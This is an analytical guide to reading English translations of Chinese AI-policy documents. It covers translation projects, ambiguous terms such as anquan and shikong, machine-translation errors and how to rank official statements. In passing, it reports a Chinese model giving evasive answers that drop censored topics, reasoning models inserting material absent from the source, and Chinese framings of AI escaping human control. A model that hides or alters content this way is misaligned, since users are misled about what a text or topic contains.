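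In its annual report, CSET (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org as its largest donors in 2025, at $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation gave at least $100,000, while Apple and Nvidia gave less. Some of these donors have a commercial interest in American policy on Chinese technology, though nothing in the catalogue suggests that they choose the documents. The US government can influence the selection more directly, because CSET provides free translations of full texts, excerpts or summaries at the request of the government, universities and nonprofits. CSET may refuse or prioritize requests and limit who sees the results, so the public catalogue may not include every translation.

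CSET also publishes "snapshots", short posts that group its translations on one theme, and a bilingual glossary of more than 15,000 terms, which Murphy compiles alone. ETO, the CSET data project that hosts the glossary, warns that many entries are tentative because he is not an expert in most of the technical fields involved. The terms all come from documents that CSET has translated, so a term's absence doesn't show that it is rare in Chinese. Murphy mostly keeps institutions' official English names, with some exceptions. For example, he writes "Central Propaganda Department" where the Party writes "Central Publicity Department", so readers who search for only one name will miss texts that use the other.

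DigiChina began in 2017 as an informal effort by people at several universities, think tanks and consultancies. It was first based at New America and is now at Stanford University. DigiChina names the Ford Foundation as its main funder and an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT as an earlier funder. It defines its scope by subject, such as data governance, AI and technological self-reliance, and states no criteria for choosing documents. Besides full translations, it publishes lexicon entries, which explain how Chinese writers use a term such as "agentic AI", and forums, in which specialists answer the same question about a new document.

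Translation seems to have become a smaller part of DigiChina's work. Of the ten posts in its newsletter archive from January 2023 to May 2025, only one is headlined as a translation, of the draft rules on generative AI. DigiChina's output since the start of 2025 includes an article on China's AI safety institute, the forum on Xi's Politburo session, a December 2025 paper on Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and a March 2026 forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan.

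Interpret: China is CSIS's translation archive. According to CSIS's *Interpret*, the archive started in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, and Carnegie is its current funder. It is the only one of the five projects with detailed published criteria for choosing texts. CSIS considers the standing of the author and publisher, how widely others cite the document, and whether it shows the range of debate. It also considers whether a text represents the official line or makes a new argument that might affect policy, and whether its author means to send a signal. Outside specialists comment on groups of translated texts. The list of these commentaries on CSIS's main website has nothing later than April 2024, although the archive includes texts up to 2025.

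Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, which summarises documents and quotes short extracts but doesn't translate them in full. Most entries have separate parts on the document's background, content and implications. Issue 24, from December 2025, covers seven documents, chosen for what they contribute on the risks of advanced AI. Concordia AI doesn't name a funder in the newsletter.

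Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, a newsletter of what he calls "(sometimes) weekly" translations. Readers can choose to pay, but everyone gets the same content. He published 12 issues between 9 March and early June 2026. Some contain a full translation, others a partial one, and his regular round-ups only summarise recent articles.

### How choosing texts distorts the picture

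A translated collection can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study in the translation journal *Babel*, compared 335 texts in CSIS's Interpret: China with their Chinese originals. It found that the slant came less from differences between the Chinese and the English than from which texts CSIS selected and how it presented them. The collection covers China mainly in terms of security competition and economic development, with bursts of material on Taiwan and military tension. The translators often preserved the originals' grievance and urgency, but CSIS's framing could change how readers understood them.

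The study uses critical discourse analysis, which looks for power and ideology in language, so its emphasis on ideology is not surprising. CSIS also set out to cover strategic subjects, and its readers don't expect a sample of all Chinese writing. A more serious limitation is that the study examined only texts that CSIS translated, so it can't show how much they differ from other Chinese writing. It does suggest that someone checking a translated collection should worry more about which texts were selected than about mistranslated sentences.

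Translators' choices can greatly distort how common a theme appears. In an invented example, Chinese journals publish 10,000 articles on AI policy, of which 500 (5%) say that AI may escape human control. Translators find these interesting and translate 10 of them, along with 40 of the other 9,500. An English reader then finds the theme in 10 of 50 articles, or 20%, four times its true share. In the notation used for CNKI, the relative visibility k is about 4.75. If those 500 articles were also half as likely as others to open abroad, and translators chose only from articles that opened, the combined k would be about 2.4 (0.5 × 4.75) and the reader would see the theme in 11% of articles. The two biases would partly cancel, but in practice nobody knows either value of k.

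Some of CSET's older choices show a preference for unusual texts. It translated a 2017 list of technical posts at a group of research institutes in Hefei because it considered the list "an unusually detailed example" of efforts to recruit foreign scientists. That is a sensible reason to translate the list, but not to treat it as typical. Several other translations from those years also concerned schemes to recruit talent from abroad, which worried American officials at the time.

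How quickly a translation appears can also show what its readers want. On 27 July 2026 China's commerce ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. Murphy translated CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) the same day. By contrast, a draft Chinese standard on labelling training data came out in April 2024, and CSET's translation followed in October 2025 (CSET, 2025). Part of the reason is that a press answer is shorter and takes much less work to translate than a technical standard. But for about 18 months, English readers had no CSET translation of a document that may matter more to Chinese companies than the ministry's answer.

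### What a count of recent items shows

Published listings allow a rough test of the claim that translators favour striking texts about the United States. The table sorts 18 CSET translations by type, along with the 12 ChinAI issues from March to June 2026 and the documents in one issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The CSET translations appeared in 2025 or 2026, and the original documents date from 2024 to 2026. The list of translations comes from CSET's publication pages, snapshots and footnotes, and from two ETO digests of Chinese technology news, *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) and *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026).

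| Items | Official documents | Reports by think tanks or expert committees | Scholars' articles | Other, or unclear from the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 18 translations | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChinAI, 12 issues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| AI Safety in China, 7 documents in issue 24 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The CSET result goes against half of the claim. The 18 documents, four of them drafts, are relevant to policy and include the Party's proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the State Council's "AI Plus" document, and plans for electronics, manufacturing and brain-computer interfaces. But few are dramatic, and only the commerce ministry's answer is directly about the United States. A reader who relied on this list would learn a lot about ministries' plans but nothing about what Chinese scholars disagree on, and might conclude that people in China write about AI only to promote industry.

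The list is probably incomplete. CSET's file numbers rose from t0676 to t0693 between two translations dated 13 and 27 July 2026, which suggests that CSET either finishes more work than these listings show or assigns numbers in advance. The mix has also changed over time. A snapshot by CSET (2023) collects seven translated reports on the AI industry, all by Chinese think tanks. CSET chose that theme for the snapshot, so the reports may not be typical of its translations at the time, but they show that it then had a substantial stock of such reports.

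The three types that the test was meant to compare don't fit ChinAI well. Eight of the 12 titles are about companies, the industry, competition with America or surveillance on campuses. One announces a report by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, and the remaining three are round-ups or an anniversary issue. Ding draws heavily on the Chinese technology press, which academic databases and lists of official documents leave out. One item in Ding's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, for example, comes from Naojiti, a technology media platform in Tianjin. Such articles are good evidence of what engineers and investors are discussing but weak evidence of what the state wants.

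Translators and newsletters also choose which parts of a document to emphasize. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay calling for a comprehensive AI law. The newsletter AI Safety in China put his proposal that the State Council be able to suspend extremely dangerous AI development in its headline, and noted in the text that this was not the essay's main focus. The headline is accurate and suits a newsletter on AI safety, but someone who reads only the headline may take Zhou for a specialist in catastrophic risk. Most of his argument is about fragmented rules and weak enforcement.

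### How translation changes a text's career

An article in Chinese competes for attention with thousands of others, but its English translation may be the only article on its subject that a foreign analyst can find, quote and link to. The analyst's readers will then find it too. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a short paper that cites DigiChina's 2017 translation of the State Council's AI development plan. That plan is authoritative and still worth quoting, but a minor article can also be cited for years once it is translated.

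Translation also removes signs of a source's rank. A Chinese reader can see whether an article is from *Qiushi* or a provincial university's journal, and probably knows the author's standing. The English version has the translator's cover instead of the journal's. CSET puts its own branding on finished translations unless the requester asks otherwise, so a State Council plan and a company's market report look alike.

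The wording then tends to grow stronger with each citation. One analyst may write that "Huang and Yao argue" something, the next that "Chinese scholars argue" it, and a third that "Beijing believes" it. Collecting texts into a set can have the same effect, as when Creemers drew "China's approach" from four texts that CSIS had translated together, one of them co-written by a master's student. If five English reports make the same claim about China, it is worth checking whether they all rest on one translation, in which case they count as one source.

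News coverage can exaggerate a text's importance even faster. In the summer of 2025, after the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips, a commentary appeared under the title "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" According to Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, outlets around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, and took it as a serious rebuke by the Party. David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, examined the commentary's context and concluded that it was much less serious and was meant to kick up a fuss.

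### Why the projects are still worth using

Without these projects, most foreign readers would read no primary Chinese text. Graham Webster, who leads DigiChina, often heard people in Washington say that Chinese technology policy was secret, though much of it was public for anyone who read Chinese. In Stanford's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 American election, he said he hoped translations would replace caricatures such as an "AI arms race" with the "real and messy evolution" of policy. DigiChina's translations don't guarantee that, but others who have read the same text can at least correct an analyst's mistakes.

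Alternatives to these projects have problems too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lost in Translation* found poor selection, poor translation and misinterpretation in American intelligence agencies' handling of Chinese sources, and noted that many of the people doing this work were not proficient in Chinese. Outsiders can check a public translation against the original it links to, but they usually can't check the agencies' work.

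China's own English versions are another option, but they serve the government's purposes. Mokry (2022), who studied differences between Chinese foreign policy statements and their official English versions, describes foreign ministry translators who weigh every word repeatedly. He also cites research on the premier's press conferences, where the interpreters' choice of English tenses helped present the government as efficient and responsive. A reader who has both an official and an independent translation can compare them and look up the passages where they differ.

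Software has weakened part of the case for these projects since Webster gave his interview. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which the newsletter Sinocism produced with an AI system, presents the whole plan in Chinese and English side by side. Anyone with similar software can now get a rough English version of a document on the open web. They still have to know that the document exists, who issued it and what it replaced, and the projects' notes are most useful for this.

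A good note explains how a text relates to other texts. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) opens by explaining that the statement was the government's first direct response to the American accusations about the company Moonshot AI and its model Kimi K3. Footnotes in CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) link to translations of the two higher-level documents that the plan carries out. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Murphy points out that the new plan repeats an older call for companies to lead innovation and gives it a chapter, and he infers that the leadership thinks the problem has got worse. Someone reading only the new plan would probably have skipped the phrase as routine.

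Notes can also keep readers from overstating a document's official standing. When a committee of the World Internet Conference published a report in November 2025 warning of threats to human survival, AI Safety in China noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts, not yet the political leadership, were behind this kind of discussion. Without the note, a foreign reader could easily attribute the report to the regulator that organises the conference.

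### A checklist for using a translation

The checks below take about half an hour for a short document. Most of them need little or no Chinese.

1. **Open the original.** CSET's files give the address of the Chinese text and an archived copy, which matters because official links break. A reader without Chinese can still compare the title, date, length and number of sections, and can run the passage to be quoted through translation software. If the two English versions differ in substance, someone who reads Chinese should look at the passage.

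2. **Check who issued it and where.** The name of the translating project is no substitute for the issuer's. A citation should give the author, the institution and the Chinese outlet before it mentions CSET or DigiChina.

3. **Check the dates and the draft status.** A translation has at least two dates, and the Chinese one matters more. The title often shows whether a document is a draft for comment (征求意见稿) or a version for trial implementation (试行).

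4. **Read the translator's notes.** Footnotes explain uncertain terms and link to related documents. The introduction is different, because there the project gives its own view of what matters in the text. It is best to read it again after the text and ask whether the document supports it.

5. **Look for omitted parts.** The web page for CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* shows only an opening extract, and the complete translation is in a separate file. In Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the text is labelled a first half, and Ding limits one of his observations to what he had read so far. Even "full translation" needs checking. Ding (2026), in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, used that label just below a remark that he had got through only half of a 40-page report. Nobody should claim that a report never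 mentions a subject on the basis of a partial translation.

6. **Search for later versions.** China published draft rules on ethics reviews for AI in August 2025, and a final trial version followed in April 2026. CSET's English translation of the draft came out only after that, as Diplo's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026) reports. The draft would normally require emergency reviews within 72 hours, and a lawyer advising a company would need to check whether the final version kept that limit. Sometimes the final text is hard to find. CSET noted in December 2025 that China had finalised two standards on training data that April, but that it had not seen a full public copy of either. A reader in that position can cite the draft, as long as the citation calls it a draft and mentions the final version.

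## Translating the key terms

Even a complete and up-to-date translation can mislead, because several terms that recur in Chinese writing on AI have no single English equivalent. The most troublesome are anquan (安全), shikong (失控), kekong (可控) and zhinengti (智能体). Chinese readers take the meaning from context, often without noticing the ambiguity, but a translator has to choose one English term, and readers of the translation see only that term.

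### Anquan: safety or security

English speakers usually say "safety" when something might cause harm by failing and "security" when someone might attack. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that Chinese has one word for both. If an official wrote 要加强人工智能安全研究, a translator could correctly write either "Research on AI safety must be strengthened" or "Research on AI security must be strengthened", because the Chinese sentence fits both meanings. Many English readers would take the first as a call to study how advanced AI might harm people, and the second as a call to protect models from hackers or the state from its enemies.

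DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI traces worries about "security issues" from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. A translator today would probably write "safety issues", since Asimov's laws protect people from robots.

The words around anquan often show which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", where "safety" is the official translation of anquan. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) infers from the clause's position that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, akin to industrial disasters, rather than politically unwelcome output. The clause comes in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety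 and the monitoring of biological risks, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. This reading is sound, although the clause directly follows a call to strengthen cybersecurity, which counts against it. Later official texts left the scope open. An explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* mentioned the safety of large models.

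A list of risks, if the document has one, is an even better clue. TC260's national standard for generative AI services, due to take effect in November 2025, requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions on 31 "main anquan risks" (主要安全风险). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of core socialist values head the list. Some of the other risks would look familiar abroad. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) evidently discusses the same standard and translates its title as "Basic Security Requirements", which suits the contents better than "safety" would.

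Knowing who wrote or issued a text helps less in deciding whether *anquan* (安全) means safety or security. A computer scientist who writes about alignment usually means safety, and the Ministry of State Security usually means security. TC260 is harder to place because it specialises in information security, but its Framework 2.0 covers AI escaping human control as well as attacks on data.

An official English version shows which word the issuer wants foreigners to read. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI anquan pledge (人工智能安全承诺), which its English version calls a commitment on "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers thought alike about catastrophic risks. China Media Project objected that 10 of the signatories had contributed to the standard on political content, so they probably understood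 the words with that in mind. A company can test for both catastrophic risks and political content, and the English title doesn't show which the signatories cared about.

Some official English departs further from the Chinese. The network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is called 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety/Security Research Network". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its English name as the "China AI Safety and Development Association", which puts safety before development, the reverse of the Chinese order. Because the English name was chosen for foreigners, it is weak evidence of the network's priorities.

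Ryan and colleagues claim more than any of these clues support. They write that "AI safety" in China denotes a system of political control in which safety serves the state. This is largely right for the rules they base it on, which cover generative AI and similar services. But it is a poor translation of the Third Plenum's clause, which appears alongside items on food, drugs and disease. Their mistake is to give anquan a single meaning for the whole country, when its meaning has to be judged separately in each document.

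Sheehan and DigiChina both write "safety/security" when they can't tell which meaning is intended. This is honest, but a translator who does it everywhere leaves readers to work out the meaning each time. It makes sense to use the slash only where the clues conflict, and elsewhere to choose one word and explain the choice in a note.

### Shikong: three ways to lose control

Shikong literally means "lose control", and Chinese writers use it for cars, crowds and prices as well as AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is the best guide to the term. Its author, Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at another Beijing university, writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of shikong for AI. That is reason enough to distrust any English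 text that treats the word as a technical term.

Li separates two dimensions. In one, a system can't operate according to established rules or human intentions. In the other, humans lose the ability to manage the system. His definition joins them with "or", so either is enough to meet it.

A system can misbehave while a human keeps control, as when a driverless taxi misreads a junction and a remote operator stops it. People can also lose control of a system that works as instructed, such as trading software that loses money too fast for anyone to intervene. Both cases are shikong under Li's definition. Neither resembles an AI that resists being shut down, which is what "loss of control" suggests to English readers who follow AI safety.

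Li also borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps plan or coordinate its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggests both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy. A state might then have overall control of a drone swarm but not effective control of a given strike. When a military lawyer writes about shikong, the concern may be who is responsible for an attack.

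The glossary also quotes a use that fits neither dimension. Framework 2.0 has an entry that the English version renders "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The entry is about proliferation, though out of context it sounds like an AI seizing missiles. Training data include basic theory about such weapons, and extremists or terrorists could use a model to learn how to design and make them. The loss of control is over the knowledge, and the AI may be working as its developers intended.

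The English text of this entry mistakenly reads "Without insufficient management", which reverses the Chinese (如不能有效管控, "if effective control is not possible"). The intended meaning is obvious enough here, but the error shows that even a bilingual document from a good university needs checking against the Chinese.

### Counting a word that has several senses

Shikong occurs seven times in the short policy passages that Li quotes, once in a white paper on AI agents and six times in Framework 2.0.

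| Where 失控 occurs | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "Behavioral loss of control" by an AI agent | Malfunction |
| Knowledge and capabilities of weapons | Proliferation |
| Heading on trustworthy use and preventing shikong | Humans losing control |
| Shikong risks that threaten human survival | Humans losing control |
| Incidents that call for an emergency response | Unclear |
| Joint response to shikong risks | Mixed, starting with limits on uses such as weapons |
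| Regular tests of models for "technical" shikong | Unclear |

A keyword search for shikong (失控, "loss of control") would find seven mentions, but only two clearly concern humans losing control of AI, and both are in the same paragraph. The search would also miss the passage closest to the English idea of rogue AI, which is about a system that gains self-awareness and competes with humans for power. That passage uses the phrase 脱离人类控制 ("escape from human control") instead.

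Counting in English gives a different wrong answer, because the exact phrase "loss of control" appears in only four of the seven places. One of the others hyphenates it, and another has "AI loses control". In the passage about human survival, the translator turned 失控风险 ("the risk of losing control") into "uncontrolled risks", so a search for "loss of control" misses the gravest of the seven warnings.

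Counting all senses of a term together can also produce a false trend. Suppose that 40 articles in a set of journals used shikong in 2024, of which 20 were about malfunctions, 10 about dangerous knowledge and 10 about humans losing control. In 2026 the same journals publish 120 such articles, because AI agents are now on sale and often go wrong. Of the 120 articles, 90 are about malfunctions, 15 about dangerous knowledge and 15 about humans losing control. A chart of the keyword would seem to show Chinese concern about loss of control tripling, but articles about humans losing control rose by only half, and their share of the total fell from 25% to 12.5%.

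The remedy is to record, along with each occurrence of the word, what is out of control (a product, a body of knowledge, AI as a whole) and who has lost control of it. If the passage doesn't make this clear, the analyst should code it as "unclear" and report the number of such cases.

### Controllable, agents and powerhouses

Kekong (可控), "controllable", is the positive counterpart of shikong and has as many senses. Chinese leaders have long said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Sheehan found that in earlier years the context suggested national security and sovereign control over the technology, rather than a promise that humans will be able to switch AI off, as an English reader may assume. The related phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") is about supply, and usually means that China should be able to make the chips and software itself.

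The readout of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session uses "controllable" in two ways, once about AI's hardware and software and once about its risks. Framework 2.0, as quoted in the Tsinghua glossary, adds a third use, in which "safety guardrails" are to ensure the controllability of generated content. So "controllable" can describe an industry that no foreign government can cut off, an AI system that obeys people, or a chatbot that doesn't say things it shouldn't. The noun next to it usually shows which meaning is intended.

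The Chinese vocabulary for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, is less settled. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) divides the terms into those that use 代理 (daili), a representative or proxy, and those that use 智能体 (zhinengti), literally an "intelligent entity", which stresses the system's autonomy. The research institute CAICT used both 智能体 and 智能代理 in a single 2024 report, sometimes adding "AGENT" in English for clarity.

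Translating *zhinengti* literally as "intelligent entity" can make a routine document sound as if its writers believed in machine minds. "AI agent" is a plainer translation that could refer to something as ordinary as booking software. Official English titles don't always help. For the guidelines that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* uses the term "Intelligent Agents", while Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) uses "AI agents".

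Both families of terms bring up unrelated papers in searches. Daili also means a sales agent, and it forms part of the Chinese for "proxy war" (代理人战争), a common subject in security journals. Engineers have long used zhinengti in the term for "multi-agent systems" (多智能体系统), so a search of military journals will return papers on coordinating drones that have nothing to do with chatbots. An analyst who wants writing on today's agents should search for both terms, add "large model" (大模型) to narrow the results, and read a few papers from each search.

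Some stock phrases sound stronger in English translation. Qiangguo (强国) literally means "strong nation", but translators sometimes render it "superpower". A reader who learns that China intends to become a "cyber superpower" (网络强国) may picture the Cold War and an arsenal of cyberweapons. CSET's translation of a plan for AI in manufacturing uses "cyber powerhouse" and lists the alternatives in a note. In that plan, the phrase appears alongside "manufacturing powerhouse" and "Digital China". Chinese officials also speak of a strong nation in sport (体育强国) and in education (教育强国), which translators rarely render as "superpower". The slogan does cover serious ambitions in technology and network defence, but its appearance in another plan isn't news.

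Americans generally use "strategic weapon" to mean a nuclear weapon. *Tracking the DF Express* (Ji 2025), a guide to open sources on China's nuclear forces, explains that Chinese writers apply the equivalent term, 战略武器, to any weapon that could give China a decisive advantage. A Chinese writer who calls an AI-guided missile a strategic weapon may therefore be claiming less than an American reader would think.

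### What software gets wrong

Ji also tested the translation service DeepL on Chinese military texts and found it convenient and mostly accurate. But it mistranslated a headline in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, 北约军费连增虚实几何, which means roughly "How much substance is there in NATO's repeated spending increases?" DeepL translated the last two characters, 几何, as "geometry", their usual meaning in modern Chinese, but in the headline's classical style they mean "how much". In another text, DeepL translated a classical question as a statement, which could turn an author's doubt into a claim.

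A third problem is that searches can return false matches, because Chinese has no spaces between words. A search for "nuclear force" (核力量) can also find "hardcore power" (硬核力量), slang unrelated to nuclear weapons. Ji recommends looking up difficult phrases one at a time, since software does worse with whole paragraphs. This works for an odd classical phrase but is bad advice for anquan, because a single word gives the software no context and it will return the most common meaning. Analysts need to translate both individual phrases and whole paragraphs.

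Newer language models may well get 几何 right, but nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately they translate or classify Chinese security writing. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of text. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight models on the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The best produced no obvious error in 55–58% of cases and mistranslated 25–36%. Government prose is far more standardised than a classic novel, so these figures are probably much too pessimistic for a ministry's plan. They are more relevant to a general's essay full of allusions.

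In the same test, models that reason at length before answering added material that wasn't in the original more often than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason this way (8–10% for three of them, against 2.7%). This matters for quotation because an explanation added to a sentence looks to the reader like the author's own words.

Three experts who reviewed translations for *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found omitted subjects and objects, wrong words and misattributed pronouns. They chose 150 difficult passages, so their findings can't show how often such errors occur. Subjects are a problem in modern Chinese too, since writers often leave them out. In another invented example, an article says 应保留最终决策权 ("should keep the final power of decision"). English needs a subject, so the software will add one. The sentence will be about AI safety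 if the software adds "humans" and about sovereignty if it adds "the state".

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject matter. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on about 21,000 questions about Chinese and American policy. The models averaged 61.0% on the Chinese questions and 62.4% on the American ones. Among the errors it describes, models confused 监督 (jiandu), "supervision", with 监管 (jianguan), "regulation" or "oversight", the word in the Third Plenum's clause on AI. In another case, a model asked to name the main idea behind a policy on financial leasing chose the slogan "supply-side structural reform", although the policy explicitly referred to national strategies such as the Belt and Road Initiative.

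Human experts scored 88.4% on questions about a policy's meaning, while the models scored between 55% and 63% on the Chinese ones. But the experts had the documents in front of them, and the models apparently answered without them. An analyst who pastes in a document should get better results, and current models are stronger. The mistake about the slogan still matters for summaries, because a model asked for a document's main message can easily pick the most familiar phrase, which in Chinese official writing is often the least informative.

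### What Chinese software leaves out

Translation software made or operated in China may also drop passages on purpose. In another paper called *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested four Chinese translation services and the version of Microsoft's Bing Translate available in China. They found more than 10,000 censorship rules. A forbidden phrase made a service delete the line, the sentence or the entire translation, and only Alibaba's service notified the user. Tencent's service deleted the sentence "Mao Zedong was a leader of China". The tests date from late 2023, so the rules will have changed, but nobody appears to have shown that the censorship has stopped.

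Evidence on language models is newer but less direct. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. It gave no answer on 12 of them. On another 72, its visible reasoning dealt with the topic but its final answer used none of the keywords. A careless user would notice the refusals but might miss the evasions. There was no detectable censorship on the 22 technology and science topics, which is mildly reassuring for people who read about AI.

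Providers differ widely. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared 19 models on claims critical of China and found that ten treated them much like other political topics. Moonshot AI blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before its Kimi K3 could answer. Running a Chinese model on one's own computer avoids that kind of filter but doesn't change what the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. Models made elsewhere may have a milder version of the problem. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) argues that a model trained on text that has survived censorship is less likely to reflect the censored views.

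None of these studies tested the task analysts most often set, which is summarising a Chinese article they supply. Articles published in Chinese journals have already passed an editor, so they should contain less that would trigger a filter. Texts on political security are probably exceptions, because they have to name the content they forbid. TC260's list of 31 risks is full of phrases that do this. If software shortened these passages, the summary would lose the political risks and keep the technical ones, making Chinese writing look more like foreign writing on AI safety than it is.

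Uploading scanned pages may not avoid the problem. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and also found censorship, although those images differ from scanned journal pages.

### Using software to sort and people to quote

The following procedure uses machine translation only to find out which of 300 articles deserve attention, which it does well enough. A machine translation isn't enough to establish that an author wrote "safety".

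1. Number the paragraphs of each Chinese text before translating, and check that every number comes back. This catches deleted paragraphs. For deleted sentences, compare the number of full stops (。) in a few paragraphs with the number of sentences in the English.

2. Ask for a full translation instead of a summary, and have the software keep 安全, 失控, 可控, 智能体 and 代理 in Chinese characters. The English will look ugly, but the software can't then settle the meaning of the terms without anyone noticing.

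3. Translate with two systems, at least one of them from outside China. Mark the passages where they differ in substance, such as in who should act or whether a sentence is a question. Agreement proves little, since both may make the same mistake.

4. Sort the articles into relevant, doubtful and irrelevant, and keep the doubtful ones. Someone who reads Chinese should then read a random sample of the rejected articles to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed, as with the search terms for CNKI.

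5. Give every passage that the analyst intends to quote to a human reader of Chinese, together with the paragraphs before and after it. The reader needs to know the subject as well as the language. He or she translates the passage from the Chinese without seeing the machine's version, chooses a sense for each key term, and writes one line on the reason.

6. Print the Chinese term beside the English wherever the argument depends on it, and name the translator. If no reader of Chinese is available, paraphrase the passage in general terms, tell readers that the translation came from software, and leave out any claim that depends on one word. "The author calls for more research on AI anquan" is a dull sentence, but it is a safe one.

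## Telling official positions from individual arguments

After translating a Chinese text accurately, the reader still has to work out whose position it expresses. A sentence about keeping AI under human control commits the Party if it appears in a Central Committee decision, but only its author if it appears in a journal article. Foreign specialists developed tests for this long before large language models existed, mostly to judge how close China was to using force. These tests need some changes for AI.

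### How earlier China-watchers ranked texts

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller examined the warnings China issued in crises between 1961 and 2004 and sorted them into three hierarchies.

| Leaders' statements | Official protests | *People's Daily* commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, state president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial |
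| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Head of a Central Committee department, or a minister | Statement by the foreign ministry's spokesman | Observer article |
| Provincial Party chief or governor | Remark at a foreign ministry press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

An editorial (社论) ranks high because it represents the *People's Daily* as an institution, and the newspaper represents the Central Committee. A commentator article (本报评论员文章) also represents the newspaper but ranks one step lower. Godwin and Miller call a few other bylines, such as "contributing commentator", quasi-authoritative, because they carry more weight than an ordinary column without clearly committing the newspaper. They treat everything else in the newspaper, including news reports and signed articles, as non-authoritative. An analyst who writes "the *People's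 Daily* argued" may therefore be quoting a signed article by a single professor.

China's border crisis with Vietnam shows how the method works, because the rank of the source and the sharpness of the language rose together. In July 1978 only local border officials were protesting. The foreign ministry issued a strong protest in its own name on 7 November, and the *People's Daily* followed with an editorial three days later. Another editorial, on 25 December, told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. On 17 February 1979 the government announced a counterattack. Godwin and Miller warn that threats such as "cannot stand idly by" also appear often in low-level commentary, where they mean much less, so analysts should consider the authority of the source before the theme. The same advice applies to reading alarming Chinese statements about AI.

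Their method doesn't fully apply to writing on AI, because it was designed for disputes in which Beijing wants an opponent to notice each step, and most Chinese writing on AI has no such opponent. The formats have also changed. The "editorial department article", once the most authoritative kind of article in the *People's Daily*, had already disappeared when they wrote, and Xi's later reorganisation of the armed forces abolished several of the military posts they ranked. One of their rules still applies directly to AI. Chinese officials vet a leader's words before Chinese media publish them, at home or in translation, but not before a foreign newspaper does. So Xi's remark to Trump about human control of AI is safer to quote from Xinhua than from a reporter's account of the conversation.

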